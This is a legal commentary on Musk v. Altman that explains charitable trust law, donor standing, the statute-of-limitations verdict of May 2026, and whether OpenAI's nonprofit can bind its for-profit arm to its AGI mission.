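# Musk v. Altman and charitable trust law: what legal scholars and AI-governance commentators make of the case

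## The lawsuit and the idea of a charitable trust

*Musk v. Altman* is a lawsuit over how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, changed from a nonprofit research laboratory into a largely commercial enterprise. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its largest early donors, sued the organisation, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in a California federal court in August 2024. Musk argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, meaning property that its holder must use for a stated charitable purpose and that a court can protect, and that the defendants had breached that trust. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether a trust had existed.

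The founders hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most valuable work. They chose the nonprofit form partly to prevent anyone from owning it for private gain. Fairly old distinctions in charity law determine whether the law holds them to that choice and who can ask a court to enforce it.

### OpenAI's founding and Musk's donations

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, which has no owners and must use its assets for the purposes in its founding certificate. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the case, set out the undisputed history in a ruling of 15 January 2026 (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). The founders wanted "someone other than Google" to develop AGI. They stated that the technology would benefit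 the public, that OpenAI would seek to open-source it (publish it for others to use and build on), and that nobody would run the organisation for private gain. They also agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Musk and Altman became co-chairs.

According to the judge, Musk gave about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Earlier accounts gave higher totals. In a March 2025 podcast episode, 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, the host said at least $44 million and the guest said $41 million. In the same week, Meyer (2025) put the total at around $45 million in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*. None of them itemised the total, so nobody can match the difference to particular payments. The larger sums most likely came from Musk's side early in the litigation, before the exhibits established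 the payments. The $38 million figure is safer because it rests on exhibits that both sides accepted.

Musk's money reached OpenAI indirectly. He first gave it to YC.org, a charity that collected gifts for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. After that he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, which owns the money while the donor advises where it should go. OpenAI later cited the use of these intermediaries when it disputed Musk's right to sue.

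Nobody drew up a contract or a gift agreement, and the surviving record is mostly email. By 2017 the founders had come to think that donations would never pay for AGI. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. On 20 September 2017 Musk told them that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". In private notes that November, Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and a few days later that perhaps they should switch to a for-profit. Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying the rent. He gave just under $10 million, roughly a quarter of his total donations, after he left.

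In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap. The nonprofit's board kept control. OpenAI then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit into the new entity. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019, another $2 billion in 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023. Musk said the last of these deals showed him the true extent of the change. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit.

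### From complaint to verdict

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew that case in June without explanation. The federal case then went as follows:

- 5 August 2024: Musk files in the federal court for the Northern District of California.
- Early March 2025: Gonzalez Rogers refuses a preliminary injunction, an order that would have blocked OpenAI's restructuring before trial. She calls Musk's chance of proving his trust claim "a toss-up" and offers an early trial on it.
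- 15 January 2026: She denies OpenAI summary judgment, meaning a win without a trial. Four claims survive against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and one against Microsoft.
- 25 April 2026: Musk drops his fraud claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That leaves breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else) against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Microsoft still faces a claim that it aided a breach of fiduciary duty, the duty of directors or trustees to act for the purpose or people they serve.
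- 27 April 2026: The trial opens in Oakland before the judge and a nine-member advisory jury, whose verdict guides the judge without binding the court.
- 18 May 2026: After less than two hours, the jurors unanimously find that Musk missed the statute of limitations, the deadline for filing a claim. The judge agrees and dismisses the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

The dismissal that day was verbal, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). In an X post reproduced in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. His lawyer, however, only reserved the right to appeal, according to the German broadcaster DW. Musk was correct that the merits went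 undecided. The jurors answered only questions about the deadline, as the verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows. But a missed deadline is a complete defence, whether or not it is called a technicality.

That week's coverage reported a spoken dismissal and a promised appeal. It doesn't show whether the judge has entered a written judgment, whether Musk's lawyers have filed a notice of appeal, or where any appeal stands in December 2026. The docket (number 4:24-cv-04722) is the place to check before describing the case as "on appeal."

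This matters for any appeal, because the usual thirty days for filing a notice of appeal in a federal civil case run from the entry of judgment. Gonzalez Rogers had also split the lawsuit into two phases, and in January 2026 several antitrust, unfair-competition and false-advertising claims were still waiting for the second, along with OpenAI's counterclaims. A party normally cannot appeal a ruling on only some of the claims until the judge has disposed of the rest, unless she certifies the ruling as final.

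The use of an advisory jury is also unusual. Shari Diamond, a Northwestern University law professor who studies juries, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. An appeal would therefore have to challenge the judge's own findings, whatever legitimacy the nine jurors' unanimous verdict lends them.

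### Trusts, restricted gifts and nonprofit corporations

Much of the argument about Musk's money runs together three legal arrangements, each of which ties property to a charitable purpose.

In a classic charitable trust, a donor, whom lawyers call the settlor, gives property to a trustee and says what it is for. California courts look for an intention to create a trust, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. The settlor sets the terms, and no corporation needs to be involved.

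In a restricted gift, a donor gives money to an existing charity, which already has its own purposes, for a specific use or on stated conditions. The charity owns the money but may not spend it on anything else.

A nonprofit corporation is bound by its founding certificate to use everything it owns for the purposes stated there, whether the money came from a donor, a grant or the sale of a product. Lawyers in California describe these assets as "held in charitable trust", even where no settlor wrote down any terms. The phrase describes the legal status of the property, though a reader could easily mistake it for a claim that somebody set up a trust.

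Suppose a donor gives a nonprofit hospital $1 million "for its work". The hospital can spend it on nurses, a scanner or a new roof. Gonzalez Rogers relied on the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a scholarly summary of trust law that California courts often follow. Under its rules, a gift for an institution's general purposes creates no trust. The hospital's directors still cannot divide the gift among themselves, because the corporation's charitable purposes govern all its money, including this donation.

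If the donor instead writes "for cancer research," the hospital can't spend the money on repairing the maternity ward's roof. Under the *Restatement*, this second gift does create a charitable trust, with the hospital in the position of trustee, so restricted gifts and trusts overlap in practice. A donor who wanted a free-standing trust would have given the million to a bank, say, with instructions to fund cancer research wherever it was done best. Under either wording, the million would have to stay charitable if the hospital later tried to become a profit-making business. The wording determines how narrowly the hospital must use the money and whether the donor has any terms of their own to rely on.

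OpenAI argued that Musk had given "for its work", meaning that his donations went to its general purposes, in line with its charter. Musk replied that he had given on two conditions, that OpenAI stay open source and that it stay a nonprofit. In the January 2026 order, Gonzalez Rogers accepted that a donor's condition may coincide with what the charity does anyway. For example, a gift for medical research can create a trust even when the recipient is a research hospital. She left it to the trial to settle whether Musk had attached the conditions, but the question went undecided because the verdict was that he had sued too late.

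The hospital comparison is limited, though, because "for cancer research" restricts only how the hospital spends that $1 million, while "stay a nonprofit" restricts what the whole institution may become. A $1 million research gift does not turn a general hospital into a cancer institute, and a trust over $38 million would not obviously cover everything OpenAI later built with Microsoft's billions. To reach all of those assets, Musk would have had to trace his donations into them or rely on OpenAI's purposes as a corporation, which bind it regardless of who its donors were.

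### Chan Loui's criticism of the court's framing

Rose Chan Loui made much the same point about the injunction ruling in March 2025. She is a nonprofit lawyer and the founding executive director of the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits at the UCLA School of Law. She often writes about OpenAI with Jill Horwitz, a UCLA professor of law and medicine and the centre's founding faculty director, and Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at LMU Loyola Law School in Los Angeles. (These are the posts they held when they began writing on the subject in 2024.)

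Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) start from the corporation and give donors little role in their analysis. Writing in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023, they argued that even if the board dissolved the charity or rewrote its purposes, its existing assets would have to remain charitable. Whether those assets must also be used for OpenAI's particular purposes depends on the state and on any restrictions attached to them, but Delaware courts treat a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's purposes. Federal tax law also requires the certificate of a tax-exempt Delaware charity to direct whatever is left at dissolution to another charity or to government for public use.

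In the injunction ruling, Gonzalez Rogers instead reasoned that if Musk's donations had created a trust, the balance of fairness would tip towards him and preventing a breach would serve the public interest. Whether a trust existed seemed to depend on whether some emails between founders amounted to a binding agreement, and she could not decide that either way.

Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that she found the judge's concern for the public encouraging but the analysis confusing. "OpenAI is not a charitable trust," she said. It is a corporation with charitable assets, which California law describes as held in charitable trust, and that is why OpenAI had to register with the state. On her account, the assets are charitable because of OpenAI's own commitment to the public, first made in its certificate of incorporation and repeated throughout its website, not because of what Musk expected when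 he donated. So any contractual terms found in the emails would not affect the public's interest in the assets and could only help decide whether Musk is the right person to sue over them. She noted that the emails were nothing like a typical grant agreement, which would spell out the donor's expectations, and that nothing in writing provided for the money to be returned.

She also thought the ruling gave too much weight to federal tax benefits, including the deduction Musk had taken. In her view, only the tax authority could really take a position on those benefits, and the remaining issues were matters of state law. As far as she knew, OpenAI had little income to shelter from tax, and any profit from ChatGPT would be taxable in the for-profit subsidiary anyway.

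Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Meyer that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting, just as a parent cannot choose a grown child's career. That may well be right about donors, but it does not mean the nonprofit is free to convert. The corporation's purposes still bind it, and the state's attorney general can still enforce them.

Gonzalez Rogers had to rule on the claim in front of her, and Musk had pleaded a trust that he had created himself. She also quoted the dedication to "exclusively" charitable purposes in OpenAI's certificates, and wrote that the public would benefit from blocking a conversion that put those purposes at risk. Chan Loui objects to the "if", and she seems to be right, since the assets were charitable whether or not Musk had a trust. But the January 2026 order still treated the claim as one about "his charitable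 trust", and the trial concerned what the founders had promised Musk and when he should have realised that they had broken their word. Weeks before the trial, Musk changed his request, asking that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit and not to himself. That fits Chan Loui's account of whose interest was at stake better than it fits Musk's.

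## Whether a donor can sue to enforce a charity's purpose

Traditionally, a donor who thought a charity had misused a gift could complain to the state attorney general, who enforces charitable purposes for the public, but could not sue. Musk therefore had to persuade the court that a donor may sue, that giving through intermediaries did not bar his claim, that he had given for a specific purpose, and that he had sued in time. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers agreed with him on the first two points. She left the other two for trial, and he lost because he had sued too late.

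### The donor's right to sue

Section 391 of the *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* (1959) gives the traditional rule on standing, the right to bring a particular claim. It allows suits by the attorney general, a co-trustee, or someone with a "special interest", meaning a stake in the charity distinct from the general public's. It expressly excludes the settlor (the person who created the trust) and the settlor's heirs. Section 94 of the *Restatement (Third)*, published in 2012, allows the settlor to sue as well, and its commentary treats every settlor as having a special interest.

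OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the newer rule. The state's supreme court relied on the *Second Restatement* in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), which ended the attorney general's exclusive right to bring these suits by allowing trustees to sue. The court did not decide whether donors could sue, although Justice Traynor remarked in passing that donors who direct their gifts to certain purposes have an "interest" in the trust.

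In the January order, published by FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that OpenAI's argument "collapses upon a quick review of California case law". She cited state appeal rulings that treat the *Third Restatement* as an update of the *Second*. Her reading is reasonable, but the question is a little harder than she made it sound. One of those rulings held only that courts "may look to" the *Third* for guidance, and she cited no California Supreme Court decision adopting its rule on settlors.

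Her best authority was *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). The donor had endowed a chair in cardiothoracic surgery at UCLA to support basic science research. If UCLA failed to meet the conditions, the money would pass to the medical school at UC San Francisco or, failing that, to another medical school in the state. UCLA took the money, did not appoint anyone qualified, and argued that only the attorney general could sue. The appeal court held that the attorney general's power did not "in this type of case" deprive the donor of standing.

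OpenAI tried to distinguish *L.B.* by arguing that the donor there could get its money back. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the money would have gone to another medical school, not the donor, and she thought Musk's right to advise on his donations was similar. That comparison is generous to Musk, because the donor in *L.B.* had a contract with conditions and a named fallback recipient, whereas Musk relied on emails.

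California also has a statute, section 5142(a) of the Corporations Code, that lists who may sue when a nonprofit corporation breaches a charitable trust. Chan Loui listed them for 80,000 Hours in March 2025: the corporation itself or a member of it, an officer, a director, the attorney general, and a person with a contractual, property or reversionary interest in the assets (a reversionary interest is a right to get property back if a condition fails). Musk was no longer a director, so he needed an interest in the assets. Chan Loui doubted that the founders' emails gave him one.

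Ten months later Gonzalez Rogers dealt with the statute in a footnote. OpenAI argued that section 5142 did not apply to a Delaware corporation, but she held that it did, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and ran its business there. She wrote that Musk qualified through his "special interest and arguable quasi-contractual interest". A quasi-contract is an obligation that courts impose to stop someone unfairly keeping a benefit, whether or not the parties had an agreement. Neither interest fits Chan Loui's list well. The special interest comes from the Restatements and the case law, and an "arguable" quasi-contract is weak support for a right to sue. If an appeals court decided that the statute's list is complete, Musk would need a stronger argument than the one in the footnote.

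In her earlier ruling, the judge accepted in a footnote that Musk had standing as a settlor "given the modern trend in that direction". She called it a "toss-up" whether he had created a trust. Some commentators misread her as unsure about standing. The Obsolete Newsletter, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reported this in March 2025, and the 80,000 Hours host made the same mistake. The confusion is understandable, because Musk could only be a settlor if there was a trust. His right to sue therefore depended on the next part of his case.

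### The purpose of the gift

OpenAI argued that Musk had made a general gift, and that a donor whose gift already matches the charity's mission must add something more specific to create a trust. Gonzalez Rogers found no case law supporting that requirement and answered with the example of medical research at a research hospital. Musk argued that the rule against treating general gifts as trusts applied only to donors from the public, not to a charity's founders, but she set this aside as "novel, and unsupported".

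The example had narrowed by the time it reached the jury. According to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, she told jurors that a gift would have a specific purpose if it supported a hospital's research "on a particular disease", but not if it went to the hospital generally. This narrower example made Musk's case harder. He said he had given $38 million to develop AI safely and as open source, for humanity's benefit and not to enrich anyone. One disease is a small part of what a hospital does, but developing AI was all that OpenAI did. A gift for safe AI would hardly have restricted OpenAI, so Musk needed the jurors to believe he had also required it to stay open source and remain a nonprofit.

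Days into the trial, Musk argued as a fallback that California's charitable solicitations statute, which regulates how charities ask for money, had by itself created a trust. He described himself as a donor whom OpenAI had solicited and whose money it had then misused, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). OpenAI replied that the theory had "no legal or factual basis" and that the jury should not hear it.

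The theory probably appeals to Musk because, if the statute created the trust, the case would depend on what Altman and OpenAI said when they asked for money, and much less on whether Musk ever set terms of his own. It would also help ordinary donors, who almost never write conditions but do respond to appeals. Local News Matters described only the test of general and specific purposes in its account of the jury instructions, so the judge may well have kept the theory from the jury.

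### Donations through intermediaries

Under Musk's agreements with YC.org and with Vanguard and Fidelity, which ran his donor-advised funds, his payments were "unconditional and irrevocable" and he no longer controlled the money. OpenAI argued that he therefore lacked standing under Article III of the US Constitution, which requires anyone suing in federal court to have a real injury of their own.

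It relied mainly on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 Ninth Circuit decision. Philip Pinkert had a donor-advised fund at Schwab and sued over fees he considered excessive, arguing that they reduced the money he was entitled to advise on. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim because Pinkert had never reserved a right to advise on the money that paid the fees, so Schwab had not taken any advisory right from him.

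Gonzalez Rogers gave three reasons why *Pinkert* did not control Musk's case:

- Pinkert sued the fund that held his money, while Musk was suing the charity that finally received it.
- Musk relied on an advisory right that he did have and had used. Nobody could point to an occasion when a fund or YC.org had failed to pass his money on to OpenAI.
- The trial court in *Pinkert* had itself set *L.B.* apart, because the donor in *L.B.* had made a restricted gift and Pinkert had not.

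She added that a ruling for OpenAI would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts". That worry is sensible, since wealthy donors often use donor-advised funds, but it does not entirely remove the difficulty. Vanguard and Fidelity owned the money when it went to OpenAI and were legally free to ignore Musk's advice, so strictly speaking they were the donors. To call Musk the settlor, a court has to look past their legal ownership and focus on his role in suggesting the grants. The Ninth Circuit declined in *Pinkert* to say what kind of right a fund's adviser holds, so an appeal could reopen the question.

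### The deadline

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment. He sued on 5 August 2024, so his trust claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, before 5 August 2021 that he had one. The cut-off for unjust enrichment was 5 August 2022. OpenAI (2025) had argued in its motion for summary judgment that the enrichment claim was late even under the longer limit.

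Most of the evidence falls on the wrong side of the line for Musk.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk "felt he was being tricked", by his own later testimony |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, the capped-profit subsidiary; Musk does not respond |
| March 2019 | Altman sends Musk a draft of the announcement, and OpenAI publishes it; Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in the for-profit arm |
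| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests another $2 billion |
| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off for the charitable trust claim** |
| **5 August 2022** | **Cut-off for the unjust enrichment claim** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion; Musk says he now sees the extent of the change |

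If the three-year limitations period began with the announcement of March 2019, it expired in March 2022, more than two years before Musk brought this claim. If it began with his last payment on 14 September 2020, it expired in September 2023, and he was nearly eleven months late. Even if it began in March 2021, he was about five months late, although a claim brought in February 2024, when he first sued in state court, would have been in time.

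Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had not told him everything. In March 2019 Altman assured him that investors in the new company were clear they "should never expect a profit". The cap on their returns was "north of $250 billion". The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk this, or how much of its intellectual property OpenAI had moved out of the nonprofit. At trial Musk said that the first two Microsoft deals had not troubled him, but his lawyer, Steven Molo, called the third a "horse of a different color".

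The January order dates Musk's discovery of the truth to 2023, while a later FindLaw article on his testimony dates it to 2022, as OpenAI prepared to take the $10 billion. The trust claim would be timely on either date, but the unjust enrichment claim would have been too late if he had learned the truth in the first seven months of 2022.

In January, Gonzalez Rogers thought these competing accounts needed a trial. Her reasoning on lateness covered only the fraud and unjust enrichment claims, because OpenAI had attacked the trust claim on standing and purpose. The jurors then heard the timing evidence on every claim. Timing was an awkward question for both sides. OpenAI argued both that Musk should have spotted his claim years earlier and that he had never had one. Musk had to explain why he had suspected a swindle in 2017 but seen no breach until 2023.

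Swift and Miller (2026), in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, reported a finding that Musk "knew" of OpenAI's conduct before August 2021. That probably overstates the finding, because under the jury instructions it was enough that he should have known. The verdict form did not ask jurors whether he knew or only should have known, or which event started the limitations period. According to Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the jurors answered "yes" when asked whether the trust and enrichment claims were late, and skipped the remaining questions.

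A successful appeal would bring back the skipped questions. They included whether there was a trust, whether anyone had breached it, and whether either of two further defences applied, laches (an unreasonable delay that harms the other side) or unclean hands (misconduct by the plaintiff related to the claim). According to Law360, OpenAI based its unclean hands defence on Musk's attempts to hire its staff for a rival AI business.

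Few outsiders expect Musk's appeal to succeed. DW reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested after the verdict that an appeal would be difficult because whether he sued too late is a factual issue. She also said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot". Appeal courts rarely overturn such findings. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that a party can appeal such a ruling only in "a very rare circumstance". Molo said he had strong grounds for an appeal. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported that he planned to ask the judge for permission to appeal before she dealt with the lawsuit's remaining claims.

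A more promising route for Musk would be to challenge the legal test rather than the facts. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), he had argued that the breach was not complete until the 2023 deal removed the caps on investors' profits. If that deal was a separate breach with its own three-year limitations period, what he knew in 2019 would not matter. The Ninth Circuit would not have to defer to the jury on that legal question. But Musk would have to show that his lawyers raised it properly at trial, and his case would be narrowed to one transaction.

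### Other possible plaintiffs

The verdict depended on what Musk knew and when, so it does not by itself prevent anyone else from suing. The obvious candidate is the attorney general of California or Delaware. Michael Dorff, who runs a business law institute at UCLA, told The Obsolete Newsletter that the attorney general's standing comes directly from statute and is "not a big statement". He found it unusual that an attorney general might actually use it. Chan Loui doubted that a charity enforcement office would have the money or staff to fight a company like OpenAI.

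An attorney general who lacks the resources to bring a case can let a private party, called a relator, sue in the state's name under the attorney general's supervision. Musk asked for this status, and as of March 2025 Chan Loui believed he had received no reply. She said attorneys general very rarely grant it, that the California examples she had seen mostly concerned disputes over public office, and that she had not really seen it used for a charity. It is also hard to imagine an elected official choosing Musk to represent the public while he was building a competing AI company.

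Chan Loui's other suggestion was that the court itself could allow a "special interest party" to argue for the public. She listed four factors:

1. The attorney general is not exercising their authority, for instance because of inadequate funding or staff.
2. The charitable assets would otherwise go unprotected.
3. The alleged misconduct is serious or egregious.
4. The relief sought is appropriate to enforce the charity's purposes.

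She had in mind a foundation that cares about the safe development of AI. It would not need to have given OpenAI anything, so her idea is rather different from the settlor's special interest in the *Third Restatement*. She thought OpenAI's case could meet the test, though courts seldom use it. Her argument was stronger in March 2025 than it is now. Both attorneys general have since negotiated conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, so a plaintiff would have to show that they are neglecting their job, not just that they settled for too little.

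### Whether donors should be able to sue

The *Third Restatement*'s commentary gives two reasons for letting donors sue. Society has an interest in honouring the reasonable expectations of settlors and "the donor public", and donors can help monitor a charity when the attorney general is busy. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association that campaigns for donors' intentions to bind the charities they fund, has introduced a model bill in several states that would give donors a legal way to enforce those intentions. Its *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* says that gift agreements can be hard to enforce and that donors often lack standing even when they have one. Musk made the same case more forcefully when he testified that if the verdict made it acceptable to loot a charity, "charitable giving in America will be destroyed".

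On the other hand, charities need protection from what the *Holt* court called "harassing litigation". Gonzalez Rogers read that phrase as a worry about suits from the general public. That reading has some merit, since a charity has far fewer donors of restricted gifts than critics, but a single donor with enough money can also harass a charity through the courts. Musk was running a competitor when he sued, and in 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk eventually asked that any damages go to the nonprofit, but even a donor who seeks nothing for himself can benefit considerably from keeping a rival in litigation for two years.

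Still, Musk, a hostile donor with a large legal budget, got Brockman's private notes into open court, along with three weeks of sworn testimony about how OpenAI had treated its mission. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters that OpenAI had won but that "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" was now permanently public.

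A sensible compromise would be to let donors enforce conditions that the charity accepted in writing, with any money recovered going to charity rather than to the donor. That would cover a case like *L.B.*, and it would let charities know in advance who might sue them. It would probably not have covered Musk. A one-page agreement in 2016 would have helped him more than an implied contract or any other theory discussed here. The Philanthropy Roundtable hoped his case would show whether an implied contract between founders could replace a gift agreement, and it lists this among the questions the verdict left open. But Musk had given up his implied-contract claim in October 2025, when the judge made him choose between that and unjust enrichment, so even a win at trial might not have answered the question.

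## Whether a nonprofit can bind an AGI developer to a safety mission

A nonprofit can hold an AGI developer to a safety mission only if its founding certificate states a purpose definite enough for a court to apply, and its directors are not free to rewrite that purpose when it becomes inconvenient. The duty must also bind the for-profit company that builds the models, and someone must be able and willing to sue. These conditions apply whoever the nonprofit's donors were. Extending the duty to the for-profit company has caused most of the difficulty.

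### OpenAI's stated purpose

The certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015 contains nothing about safety or AGI. OpenAI attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry. In the certificate, OpenAI gave its specific purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It also promised that the public would benefit from the results and that it would try to open-source its work "when applicable".

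By 2025 the purpose had become "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by former OpenAI employees, law professors and nonprofits, takes that wording from amended articles filed on 23 April 2020. Musk was still paying OpenAI's rent at that point, and OpenAI had moved its staff into the for-profit subsidiary a year earlier. By 2025 the open-source promise had softened to saying that OpenAI would seek to "distribute" the technology for the public benefit. The current certificate therefore contains a much stronger commitment about AGI than the one in force when Musk gave most of his money, but a weaker one about open source.

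"Benefits all of humanity" is very broad. A court could probably use the phrase to stop OpenAI from handing AGI to a single investor, but would struggle to use it to decide whether a particular model needed another month of testing. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, reads safety into the phrase. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her office describes the mission as "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". Her reading matters because she is one of the two officials who can enforce the mission.

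The certificate is easy to confuse with the mission statement in OpenAI's tax returns, which has changed more often. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns for 2016 to 2024. OpenAI added the word "safely" in 2022, then cut the statement in 2024 to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofits at Tufts University, argued in Fortune (2026) that the changes put profits ahead of safety. The changes may well reflect OpenAI's priorities, but a tax return cannot amend a certificate, and the 2024 sentence matches the certificate's main clause.

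### When a charity may change its purpose

The 2015 certificate "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to its purposes. But the early bylaws made the directors the corporation's only members, so no outsider could vote on amending the certificate. The main obstacle to a change is the law on charitable assets.

Chan Loui and Horwitz explain the law on redirecting charitable assets in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), a response to OpenAI's December 2024 plan. Under that plan, a public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would make grants for health care, education and science. A board that wants to redirect charitable assets must involve the attorney general and usually needs a court's approval. The court first decides whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If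 it has, the new purpose must be as close as possible to the old one.

OpenAI would probably fail under Chan Loui and Horwitz's analysis. Its purpose was lawful and possible to achieve. It was not wasteful either, because a purpose is wasteful when a charity has more money than it needs, and OpenAI said it had too little. Courts rarely find impracticability, the remaining ground, and Chan Loui and Horwitz doubted that investors' dislike of nonprofit constraints would be enough to show it. Even if it were, grants for health care and education have little to do with OpenAI's purpose of making AGI benefit humanity.

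This is a strong argument if the plan changed OpenAI's purpose. OpenAI's answer was that it did not.

### The argument from being first

Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that, as she understood it, OpenAI saw the plan as a different way to fulfill the same purpose. It believed that it had to reach AGI first because there were "bad actors out there", that this would take capital, and that raising it meant removing the nonprofit from control.

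OpenAI's lawyers explained its need for money more fully to California's attorney general in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They wrote that GPT-3, released in 2020, needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds because OpenAI's structure did not offer ordinary shares, and those who did invest had insisted on changes. According to The Fletcher School, the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless it converted to a more traditional business. If OpenAI fell behind, its lawyers argued, AGI would belong to companies with no charitable mission.

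This argument has some merit. A lab's caution has little effect if it has no leading model, and OpenAI says in its charter, its published statement of principles, that it must be at the cutting edge to be effective. But the argument holds only if humanity is better off when OpenAI wins than when a competitor does. Not For Private Gain replied in its April 2025 letter that the best reason to trust OpenAI over its competitors was its legal duty to put humanity first, which the plan would have removed. The letter also cited reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and had broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to the team working on AGI safety.

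OpenAI had also warned about China reaching AGI first. The campaign answered that OpenAI could help another American developer instead of competing with it. The charter similarly commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Brockman said in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI".

A court seems unlikely to decide which AI developer ought to win. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui, wondered half-seriously whether a judge could survey the industry, then noted that few people in it lack a commercial stake. Chan Loui thought the argument required "so much trust on everybody's part".

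Courts also give directors considerable deference. Chan Loui expected OpenAI's directors to have liability insurance, which would protect them if they had used ordinary business judgement and reviewed the information diligently, though perhaps not if they had been reckless. The deference has a limit for charities, because Delaware's supreme court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The campaign's lawyers read Delaware law as voiding a transaction that clearly threatens the charity's purpose, even if directors with no personal interest in it approved it.

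A judge could avoid the question of the race by asking only whether the nonprofit needed to give up control to raise the money. OpenAI's conduct suggests that it did not. On 5 May 2025, under pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later its lawyers assured California that the revised plan would attract the capital it needed. This weakens the case for the December plan, though not the case for raising the money.

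### Extending the mission to the for-profit company

OpenAI's lawyers also told California that the nonprofit's charitable assets were principally its stakes in the for-profit company. The nonprofit had received a stake in 2019 in exchange for assets it transferred, at an independently appraised value. On that view, nobody had diverted any charitable property, but the charitable purpose governs the nonprofit's stakes and not the models, unless a contract or the nonprofit's control extends it further.

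From 2019, OpenAI's for-profit had a duty to the mission under its operating agreement that would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", and the nonprofit managed the company through a wholly owned entity. The December 2024 plan would have ended this arrangement.

When OpenAI reversed course in May 2025, a follow-up letter from Not For Private Gain (2025) called the change a possible step in the right direction but warned that the power to elect a company's directors is much weaker than the power to manage the company. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation's directors to balance several interests, including those of people the company affects. If the nonprofit removed a director for favouring profit, the replacement would have the same duty and might reach the same decision.

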